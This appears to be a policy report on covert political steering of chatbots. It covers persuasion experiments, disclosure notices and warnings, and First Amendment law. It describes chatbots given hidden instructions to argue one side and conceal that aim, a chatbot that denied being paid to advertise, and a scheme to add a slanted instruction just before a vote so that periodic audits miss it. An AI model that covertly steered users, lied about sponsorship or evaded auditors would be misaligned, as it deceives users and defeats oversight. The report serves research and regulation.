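Four in ten people in the hidden-steering group never encountered UBI. The chatbot raised it in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and after five weeks a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page. These changes helped raise the share to 60 percent by the end. The researchers estimate that the chatbot would have needed another 11 weeks to reach as many people without them.

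Some of that 60 percent saw UBI mentioned but never got an argument for the side the chatbot was supposed to take. Among people who completed the final survey, the secret instruction raised the share who received at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. That figure makes it possible to estimate the effect on the people who actually received an argument:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

The 0.034 is an average over the whole group, and about half of the group received no argument. If the instruction could change minds only through arguments, the entire effect occurred in the other half and was about twice as large there. Velez and colleagues report 0.068, calculated from unrounded numbers. That is still tiny, roughly a tenth of a point on the five-point scale.

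The open conversation moved opinions about ten times as much as the hidden campaign. The hidden campaign missed half the users, but that accounts for only a factor of two. Among users who did receive its argument, the effect was still only about a fifth of the open conversation's.

One likely reason is that the hidden arguments were shorter. In a typical steered conversation, the sentences that named UBI came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. Timing probably matters too, because the researchers surveyed people straight after the open conversation, while a hidden argument might have come weeks before the survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14 SD, about twice the overall figure. This comparison is less reliable than the main one, because who was in it depended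 on people's own habits.

Repeated attempts at persuasion did not seem to shift opinions further. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to persuade them. Participants in the top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but were no more persuaded.

### What users noticed

The hidden arguments made people slightly more suspicious. Compared with people who used the ordinary chatbot throughout, the steered group was more inclined to say that the product was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it (0.11 SD each). Velez and colleagues conclude that secret persuasion carries a commercial cost.

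That conclusion seems a little strong. Each difference is less than 0.15 points on a five-point scale and was only just statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People's trust in the chatbot didn't fall, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else. Their usage is a poor test, however, because the researchers paid them $4 for every week with at least ten conversations.

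A difference this small shows up only in the average of many people's answers, so it is weak evidence for opponents of regulation who might argue that users can sense steering for themselves. A single user who felt slightly more wary would not know which subject the chatbot was slanting, or in which direction. The open conversation was far more obvious, raising the sense of being persuaded by 1.55 SD. A company that argued more forcefully to get a larger effect would therefore run a greater risk of exposure.

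### How far the result generalises

Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Velez and colleagues tested a single issue they picked for its openness to persuasion, paid people to keep talking and added prompts that brought up the economy. They expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election. Their volunteers were also more Democratic and more politically active than registered voters in general.

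Other features of the experiment may have reduced the effect. The instruction was deliberately limited to one brief mention per conversation. The steering came only from the system prompt, so the experiment can't show what a company might achieve through post-training or by feeding the chatbot biased sources. Participants knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material, which a company's customers would not expect. The researchers planned a follow-up survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows whether the 0.034 effect lasted.

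### When researchers guarantee the conversation

The effects are much larger when people deliberately discuss politics with a chatbot. In the largest such study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The models were told to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. One version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.8 points compared with people who had no such conversation, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. These are points on the agreement scale, so a 10-point shift doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

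The study also gives some idea of how much post-training could add to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the user most, and sent that one. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of open-source models, but only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models, which were already more persuasive. The techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so auditors might find more false statements from a chatbot trained this way.

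Voters are harder to move on a presidential candidate they already know well. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 American election. The study had more than 2,300 participants, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside it in *Nature*. The share who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. The equivalent gap for Trump was 2.2 points.

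Lin and colleagues found larger gaps before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, ranging from about 6 to 10 points depending on the candidate. All these figures compare people chatbots pushed in opposite directions, so they overstate the effect of pushing people one way. Support for Harris, for example, rose by 2.1 points among Americans who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot. About a third of the change in opinion remained weeks later, according to PsyPost. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the research did not test hidden steering.

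The closest match to the 21-point result for UBI comes from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models on 19,145 people across two experiments. In the first, chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Support rose by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. The chatbots could argue at much greater length than the advocate in the video. They typed a median of 614 words in that experiment, while participants typed 68. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive overall and xAI's Grok the least, though Grok was still more persuasive than the video.

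### When the topic is certain but the bias is hidden

Hidden bias can work about as well as open persuasion if the conversation is about the relevant subject. Aldahoul and colleagues asked 1,523 Americans about proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before answering, some had a three-minute chat with a model. In some chats the model had a hidden instruction to argue one side, and in others it was told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Participants saw the same chat box either way. Steered models moved answers towards the assigned side by 10.6 percentage points more than unsteered ones.

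The unsteered models had no detectable effect, even though the researchers had picked the models that leaned furthest left or right on each topic. This suggests that deliberate instructions are a more urgent concern for regulators than the mild lean that researchers measure in most chatbots. But a three-minute conversation can't show what years of talking to a slightly slanted chatbot would do.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them it might be biased. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget among four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal version cut public safety's share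 by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

The biased versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations, such as citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices in the conservative version. Just over half of the people who used a biased version recognised the bias, and Fisher and colleagues found no sign that they were influenced less than those who didn't. The sample was too small to rule out a difference, but the result weakens the assumption that people who notice a slant will correct for it.

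Some people do react against the steering. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that gave the same accurate facts about American defence spending but appealed to different values. On average, the 336 participants moved in the direction their chatbot favoured. But a third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot arguing for cuts became more committed to their original position, as did over half of liberals who talked to the one arguing for increases. The study was small and exploratory, and the results leave out about a third of the people recruited, so these proportions are rough.

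Biased software that completes people's sentences can also influence their opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one answer. It influenced both these people's writing and the opinions they gave in a later survey.

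Several of the same researchers then tested the idea again on more political topics. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,582 people, in which participants' views moved towards the assistant's position and most were unaware of the bias. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A writing assistant has an advantage over the UBI chatbot in shifting opinions, because the user has already chosen the topic and is working on an opinion about it.

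Velez and colleagues ran a similar test on their own platform before the UBI experiment began. For nine days, some participants' chatbots had a hidden instruction to present social media as good for mental health, while the other chatbots were told to give both sides. The researchers paid all participants to discuss social media and mental health. The one-sided instruction moved opinion by 0.17 SD, about five times the later UBI effect. The shift was 0.10 SD three weeks afterwards and no longer detectable by nine weeks. This instruction went further than the UBI one, telling the chatbot not to volunteer any harms and to search for favourable evidence. Even so, the test makes it hard to attribute the small UBI effect to an unpersuasive chatbot or unusually stubborn users.

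### Why the large and small effects are compatible

To persuade someone, a message must first reach them and then convince them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that most research on AI persuasion measures only whether the message convinces people. If a slanted conversation would change the minds of 10 percent of the people who had it, but only 5 percent of users had one, it would change the minds of 0.5 percent of all users. An experiment that put every participant in the conversation would correctly report 10 percent, while a study that followed all users would correctly report 0.5 percent.

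The UBI experiment also shows that reaching people through conversations about other topics can make a chatbot less persuasive. To stay hidden in a conversation about household budgets, the chatbot had to keep its argument short, and the short argument convinced few people. When the user has asked about the political topic, the chatbot can argue at length without seeming odd, so the experiments with guaranteed conversations are a better guide to the effect of steered answers about politics. The UBI experiment is more useful for estimating what would happen if a company slipped political remarks into conversations about other topics.

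Companies such as OpenAI and Google can also reach voters more easily than an outside campaign can, because they already have users. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 using traditional methods. But they considered the chatbot harder to use on a large scale, because a campaign has to find people willing to talk to it.

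### People who ask how to vote

A voter who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure gives it a chance to steer their opinion, which the UBI chatbot usually lacked. None of these experiments secretly steered a chatbot's answers to people who had sincerely asked for voting advice, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Velez and colleagues expect it to be limited, because such requests are rare and the people who discuss politics with chatbots tend to be politically engaged and hard to persuade.

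That is more convincing for a presidential race than for an obscure one. Somebody who follows national politics closely may still know nothing about the candidates for a county judgeship, and voters were more likely to ask Claude for help deciding on such races. The effects of 2 or 3 points that Lin and colleagues found in the United States are probably the better guide to a presidential vote, while the effects of 10 points or more in the policy experiments seem more relevant to a little-known ballot measure.

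Suppose one million people vote on a measure, 2 percent of them ask the same chatbot how to vote, and hidden steering switches a net 10 percent of those from yes to no. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so these 2,000 switches change the margin by 4,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points. This would decide only a very close contest, but the chatbot's company would have had to slant just 20,000 conversations.

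Slipping remarks into other conversations could in theory also shift 2,000 votes, if 20 percent of those voters used the chatbot for any purpose and the hidden remarks shifted 1 percent of them. This estimate is much less certain because the 1-point effect may be zero, and the figure comes from a chatbot that argued against whatever each user already believed. A company that wanted the measure to fail would gain nothing from steering people who already planned to vote no.

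### Steering on many issues at once

A company could also push its users generally left or right, which would give it more conversations to steer, though perhaps fewer than one might expect. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, abortion came up in 0.04 percent of conversations, immigration in 0.3 percent and the war in Iran in 0.7 percent. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent, more than the other three combined.

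Small shifts on several issues might still add up. Someone who moved slightly to the right on taxes, policing and immigration could also become more likely to vote Republican, but these experiments didn't test for that. A broad campaign would be easier to catch, because auditors could detect it with many questions and users would probably grow more suspicious, so a company that cared about one result would do better to slant a single topic.

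### Close elections and timing

Velez and colleagues acknowledge that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. That would depend on how many voters used the chatbot and whether the effect lasted until they voted. The shift in the social-media test faded by about 40 percent within three weeks, and more than half of GPT-4o's effect in the British study was gone after a month.

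A company trying to influence a vote would therefore have good reason to wait until the last few days, when people also ask chatbots more questions about the election. It could add a slanted instruction on the Friday before the vote and delete it on the Wednesday after. An auditor who tested the chatbot monthly would probably miss the instruction, but a dated prompt history would record both changes.

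## Whether disclosure protects the audience

If a chatbot is given a political slant just before an election, a prompt history can expose it only after people have voted. A notice inside the conversation could reach them while they are still deciding, but it protects them only if they read it and it changes how they treat the answer.

### Why recognising persuasion should weaken it

The usual theory comes from consumer research. In 1994 Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued that people learn how salespeople and advertisers try to influence them, and use this "persuasion knowledge" whenever they recognise an attempt. People might then look for flaws in the argument, think of counterarguments or leave. Psychologists also describe reactance, the urge people feel to resist when someone seems to be pushing them towards an opinion.

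On this theory, a notice helps only if it reveals an aim that people hadn't recognised. The word "advertisement" adds almost nothing to a soap commercial, but the same label on something that looks like a news report could change how viewers interpret all of it.

Recognition doesn't make people immune, though. The open conversation about universal basic income changed opinions even though users plainly recognised it as persuasion.

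### An experiment with three kinds of notice

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr have run the most direct test of a chatbot disclosure rule. In late July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot for two to six rounds. They instructed the chatbot to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, without revealing that goal. They chose issues on which an earlier study had found strong persuasive effects, so that there would be persuasion for a disclosure notice to reduce.

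About a third of participants saw no notice. Another third saw an AI-identity label using the European Commission's badge. The rest saw the same label plus an intent disclosure, which began "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". The disclosure also named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the chatbot's instructions and revealed that the chatbot was supposed to hide its aim. Participants in both labelled groups had to stay on the notice page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the main message throughout the chat. The chatbot had no information about which notice people had seen, so it couldn't adapt to it.

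| Result | No notice | AI-identity label | Intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the chatbot's side, on a 100-point scale | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Participants who knew they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Participants who correctly recalled their notice | Not applicable | 97.8% | 79.1% |
| Participants who openly disagreed with the chatbot | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

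After adjusting for people's starting opinions, the researchers could rule out an effect of the AI-identity label much larger than two points in either direction. People had seen the label, but they already knew the information in it. Nearly 30 percent of the group shown no notice remembered seeing an AI label.

The intent disclosure reduced the shift by almost seven points compared with either of the other groups, and the estimates showed a reduction on all 60 issues. People shown the disclosure argued back more, as the theory predicts, and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not noticeably angrier. Some didn't remember the disclosure afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced the shift by about 8.6 points among people who took it in.

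The intent disclosure also lowered people's opinion of the campaign behind the chatbot. On seven-point scales, people who saw it rated the campaign's methods 0.34 points less acceptable than people who saw only the AI label did, and they supported penalties against the campaign 0.35 points more. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an earlier experiment in which 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain judged descriptions of campaign outreach. They judged openly persuasive outreach more harshly than informational outreach, and chatbots more harshly than human campaigners.

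A sponsor that disclosed its steering would therefore lose both influence and goodwill. That gives companies a reason to stop steering, which would protect users better than any notice could, but also a reason to conceal it.

The intent disclosure combined the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide that aim, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Learning that a chatbot has orders to conceal something may be especially off-putting, but a company that complied with a disclosure law would have little reason to give such orders. Its notice might therefore work less well than the one in the experiment.

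Participants also saw the notice only once. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people might get used to it, and that a dishonest company could write a misleading one, so they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. It is unclear how well the result applies to a general-purpose assistant. The researchers told every participant that the chat was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even those without a notice had a clue about its purpose. Users of an ordinary chatbot would not have that clue, so an intent disclosure could tell them more. But they would also be busy with something else and, unlike the participants, would not be paid to read it.

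### Why naming the author isn't enough

An AI-identity label can fail to make a message less persuasive even when it tells people something new. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gave 1,601 Americans a short argument about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An AI wrote all the arguments, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an "expert AI model", told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

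The arguments raised agreement by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, while only 31 percent of people without a label had guessed that an AI wrote the text. New information about the author evidently isn't enough to make arguments less persuasive if it doesn't reveal what the author wants. But the word "expert" may have offset some distrust, and the results reflect attitudes to AI in 2024.

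Earlier research was less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written, and another in which the label made little difference. The results may differ partly because of what researchers measured. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily predict whether it changes their minds.

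Labels on AI-generated images seem to work. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph of a politician taking a bribe is worthless as evidence once people know that software made it, but the quality of an argument against a tax doesn't depend on who wrote it.

### Warnings that don't depend on the company

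A general warning about chatbots would be simpler than an intent disclosure, because no company would have to admit to anything. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested one on 3,208 Americans. The warning said in a few sentences that chatbots can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

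In the first of two experiments, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, on subjects such as immigration and the death penalty. The chatbot generally argued against the participant's initial view. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 37 to 60 percent.

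The estimate that warnings cut the chatbots' influence by half depends partly on how one averages the results. Without a warning, the chatbots moved people by about 8.4 points on average, but this varied widely between topics. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the change by only 2.06 points. The effect is still clear, but "half" makes it sound more precise than it is.

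In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. Together, the general warning and this detail reduced persuasion by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the warning alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. With roughly 400 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But the result suggests that people may mainly need to know that the chatbot could be trying to persuade them, since they can often work out which side it is on once a conversation about a single issue begins. They would have far fewer clues in a conversation about household budgets.

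Warnings about partisan bias had a smaller effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. In three rounds of conversation, GPT-4.1 tried to talk each of 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. Others read a stronger version that included political donations by Sam Altman and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

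Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the milder partisan warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23 and 28 percent. Both reduced it significantly more than a bland caution that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, so they didn't simply stop listening.

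Everyone in the partisan-warning groups learned that the chatbot leaned against their own party. A real notice would also reach people on the chatbot's side, and some of them might find it reassuring. The experiment can't show whether a Republican would resist a chatbot more after learning that it had instructions to favour Republicans.

DiGiuseppe and Robison told their chatbot to be truthful, and it argued for the consensus among academic economists, so the warnings made people less willing to accept corrections. Among those who had strongly held a misconception, 34 percent completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22 percent after the stronger warning. A law that put the same warning on every chatbot could make honest answers less persuasive as well as slanted ones.

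Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's general trust in AI, while DiGiuseppe and Robison found a small one. Neither experiment tested whether a warning helps people tell a slanted chatbot from an honest one, which Orchinik and Rand name as a priority for future research. Even if an intent disclosure reduces persuasion no more than a general warning, it has an advantage in helping people tell the two apart, because it would appear only on chatbots that somebody is steering.

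Teaching people about chatbots in advance may also help. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that playing the part of a model in training for about 15 minutes made people less susceptible to AI persuasion. Schools or libraries could offer a similar exercise without AI companies' cooperation, though it wouldn't tell people which chatbots were slanted.

### Whether people notice the label

Most of these experiments put the notice directly in front of people. Political advertisers and websites have usually made their disclaimers less prominent, and research suggests that many people miss them or learn little from them.

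In 2018 Facebook began stating on political advertisements who had paid for them. Binford tracked the eye movements of 120 people to test the new wording. They looked at it, but it didn't improve their understanding of who had paid. In another eye-tracking experiment, with 177 people, most never looked directly at the disclaimers on political advertisements.

*Effectiveness of Online Political Ad Disclosure Labels* (Dobber, Kruikemeier and colleagues, 2021) concluded that labels "may be less effective than regulators imagine" and should not be the main transparency measure. Several of the same researchers, including Dobber, later tested two kinds of notice, based on the EU's Digital Services Act and a proposed American law, the Honest Ads Act, on 1,331 people. *Shielding citizens* reports that both notices made people more aware of the persuasion but had only a slim chance of making the advertisements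 less effective. That is disappointing if the notices are meant to protect voters, though it may be acceptable if the aim is to inform them.

Labels on news articles have a similarly mixed record. *Political bias indicators and perceptions of news* found that stating an article's political lean didn't change how much bias readers saw in it overall, but did affect which direction of bias they saw.

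Labels inside chatbot answers can be just as easy to miss. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot for everyday tasks, either with product advertisements worked into its replies or without them. For some participants, every reply with an advertisement had a small blue "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner. About half of that group (29 people) did not notice the link, and only four people clicked it. Tang and Shin later described the finding in an article for general readers and warned that chatbots could influence political views in the same way.

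Participants who saw unlabelled advertisements from GPT-4o, the better of the two models tested, rated its answers as more credible than those of the advertisement-free version. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. About 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop, far more than clicked the link. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. A disclosure rule should therefore also require a chatbot to answer truthfully when a user asks whether it is taking sides.

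A label may not protect people even when they see it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 Americans each chose an e-book, and the researchers randomly designated one in five books as sponsored. When a chatbot secretly promoted the sponsored books, 61.2 percent of people chose one. When the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5 percent still chose one.

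The difference was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the true reduction could be as large as 12 points, or there could be none. The researchers also ran the two versions a few weeks apart, which weakens the comparison. And few people choosing a book have a position they want to protect, unlike people defending a political opinion. Still, this is the strongest evidence against assuming that any clear notice will halve a chatbot's influence.

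The transcripts suggest that the labels did so little partly because they marked only the sponsored books. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the unsponsored books and describing them flatly, and the labels drew no attention to either. A chatbot could treat candidates in the same way, praising one modestly while finding a small problem with each of her opponents. A "Sponsored" label beside her name would not warn voters to be suspicious of those problems.

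### What a useful notice would say

The notice should state the chatbot's aim in words that apply to the whole answer. For the invented data-centre tax, it might read: "We have instructed this chatbot to argue against Measure 12. The No on 12 committee is paying us." If nobody had paid, the company would replace the second sentence with a statement of its own financial interest, or leave it out if it had none. The notice could link to the full instructions.

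The notice should appear just before the first affected answer and stay visible while the conversation remains on that subject. A notice at sign-up would reach people months before they asked about Measure 12, and a small link below the answer would repeat the design that half of Tang and colleagues' participants missed. In a spoken conversation, the chatbot would have to read the notice aloud. Companies should show it only when an answer is subject to a political steering instruction, since people who see it above unrelated answers will soon stop reading it.

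This timing would be awkward for a company that slips political remarks into conversations about other subjects. The tactic depends on subtlety, which a prominent notice would destroy. If the company had to put a notice above one sentence about basic income in an answer about household budgets, it would probably drop the sentence.

When people ask about politics directly, even a good notice would leave much of the influence in place. If an intent disclosure halved the 2,000 switched votes in the earlier ballot-measure example, 1,000 votes would still switch, changing the margin by 2,000. Whether that is acceptable is a political judgement, but voters would at least have had a chance to discount the advice.

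Like other disclosure duties, a notice would work poorly for steering done through post-training or planted web pages. A company that intends to deceive its users can also leave the notice out.

Such a company might even benefit when others disclose their steering. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* describes earlier research on fact-checking in which labelling some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without labels. If voters came to expect a notice from any chatbot that takes sides, they might trust a secretly slanted one more than they do now.

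## Whether a disclosure duty would survive American free-speech law

If a state ordered a chatbot company to display "We have instructed this chatbot to argue against Measure 12", the company would probably sue under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. No court appears to have ruled on a duty to disclose a chatbot's political steering, so predictions must rely on cases about social media, election spending, advertising and, since 2025, AI.

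### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech, and whose

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that a platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show and how to arrange them. The government therefore can't step in "to 'un-bias' what it thinks biased".

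Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue in a joint comment to the FTC that the same principle protects chatbots. A developer also makes expressive choices when it selects training material, rewards some answers over others, and writes instructions. Courts have protected computer code, search results, and video games whose content changes with what the player does.

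One of the cases they cite involves something close to covert political steering. In 2014 a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit by pro-democracy activists who accused Baidu, a Chinese search engine, of leaving their work out of its American results. The judge treated that choice as protected editorial judgment. But the activists were suing over the omission itself, and the case did not address whether a law could make Baidu disclose it.

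Sayyed is more cautious, because *Moody* did not decide how the First Amendment applies to AI training. In a separate opinion in that case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett left open whether a platform that hands its decisions about posts to a language model is still making a human, expressive choice. Covert steering largely avoids that doubt because, by definition, somebody chose the slant. But the stronger a regulator's evidence that a company steered its chatbot on purpose, the more it helps the company argue that the steering was its own speech.

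An early ruling on chatbot output came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, comparing its chatbots to characters in a video game. She was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", a position that AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticizes. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's messages, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*.

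The free-speech group FIRE argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that Conway had misused Barrett's opinion. An appeals court is unlikely to resolve that dispute in this case, which ended in a settlement, according to Midwestern Citizen's *When Chatbots Talk*. The question came up again in another case in October 2026, when the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University urged a federal court to reject OpenAI's free-speech defence, as Law360 reported in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

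Lawyers disagree mainly about how much of a chatbot is expressive. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that its output is speech rather than conduct. At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Barthold, by then at NetChoice, the trade group behind the *Moody* case, put users' rights first, arguing that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though he has no First Amendment rights himself. Another panellist, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said that some of what developers do is expressive "but a lot of them are not". Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants courts to hold the companies accountable for harm their products cause.

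Courts are also still working out which social media design choices count as expression. In August 2026 a federal judge in California declined to block a state law restricting personalised feeds, according to Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacked the ruling for protecting a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it.

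Whether a disclosure rule would survive depends partly on whose free-speech right is at stake. If the right belongs mainly to users, the rule looks fairly harmless, because they still get every answer they would have received and also learn something about where it came from. If the right belongs to the company, the required notice is compelled speech. The company would probably invoke both its users' right and its own, and lawmakers would be wise to assume that a court will treat a deliberately slanted answer as protected speech.

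### The tests a court could apply

Courts uphold many disclosure rules even when the rules apply to fully protected speech. How closely courts examine a rule depends on what it makes people disclose. The table summarizes the four main tests, from hardest to easiest for the government to pass.

| Test | Where courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that regulate speech because of its content, including orders to say something specific | A compelling need, and a law that restricts no more speech than necessary |
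| Exacting scrutiny | Disclosure of political money and of people's ties to groups | An important purpose, a strong link between that purpose and the information demanded, and reasonably careful limits |
| *Central Hudson* test | Regulation of commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial purpose that the law directly serves without going further than it needs to |
| *Zauderer* test | Factual, uncontroversial notices that businesses must give their customers | A reasonable connection to the government's purpose, and no undue burden |

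Exacting scrutiny comes from election law. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court recognised that naming political donors can invade their privacy, but it upheld a requirement to disclose them because the information helps voters and deters corruption. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) let corporations spend freely on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld disclaimers on advertisements for a film attacking Hillary Clinton. The Court reasoned that transparency helps voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages". Someone who doesn't know that a campaign paid for a chatbot's answer lacks the information to do this.

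*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) made the test harder to pass by requiring the government to tailor a disclosure law narrowly to its purpose, though the law doesn't have to be the least restrictive option. California had required charities to give the state the names of their largest donors, but officials hardly ever used the lists. The Court struck down the rule because the state was collecting far more than it needed. A state that demanded every AI company's internal files in case they proved useful would probably lose for the same reason.

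Some political speakers also have a right to stay anonymous. In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio opposing a school tax and signed some of them only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 under a law requiring a name and address. The Supreme Court ruled for her in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). A lobby that secretly paid to change a chatbot's answers about Measure 12 could cite the case, which also concerned a vote on a tax. But McIntyre was an individual distributing her own leaflets, and anyone who took one could see that it was an argument. The lobby would be paying to put its argument inside a product that people consult for help.

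The two commercial tests are more lenient because the law protects advertising less than political speech. Philip Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court let the state require that information because it was purely factual and uncontroversial. A chatbot notice would probably survive if a court applied this test.

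The Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *NIFLA v. Becerra* gave companies a better chance of avoiding the lenient test. The Court struck down a California law that required centres opposed to abortion to tell clients about state services, including abortion. The notice was factual, but the Court said abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies can now argue that the lenient test doesn't apply to a true statement if its subject is controversial, and they could plainly argue this about a notice on a chatbot's politics.

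Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, trace the consequences in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states. In 2019 the court upheld a mandatory notice about radiation from mobile phones because the notice didn't make shops take sides in a heated political dispute. But in 2024 it applied strict scrutiny and blocked a California law requiring social media companies to report on how they handled hate speech, racism and misinformation. The judges objected that the state was making companies discuss politically fraught subjects in categories the state had chosen. They suggested that a law could instead require companies to publish their existing moderation policies.

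Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges implicitly distinguish notices that explain how a product works from those that make a company criticise itself or adopt the government's view. They advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments. This distinction isn't a formal rule, and courts have also struck down warnings about chemicals because scientists disagreed about the danger.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

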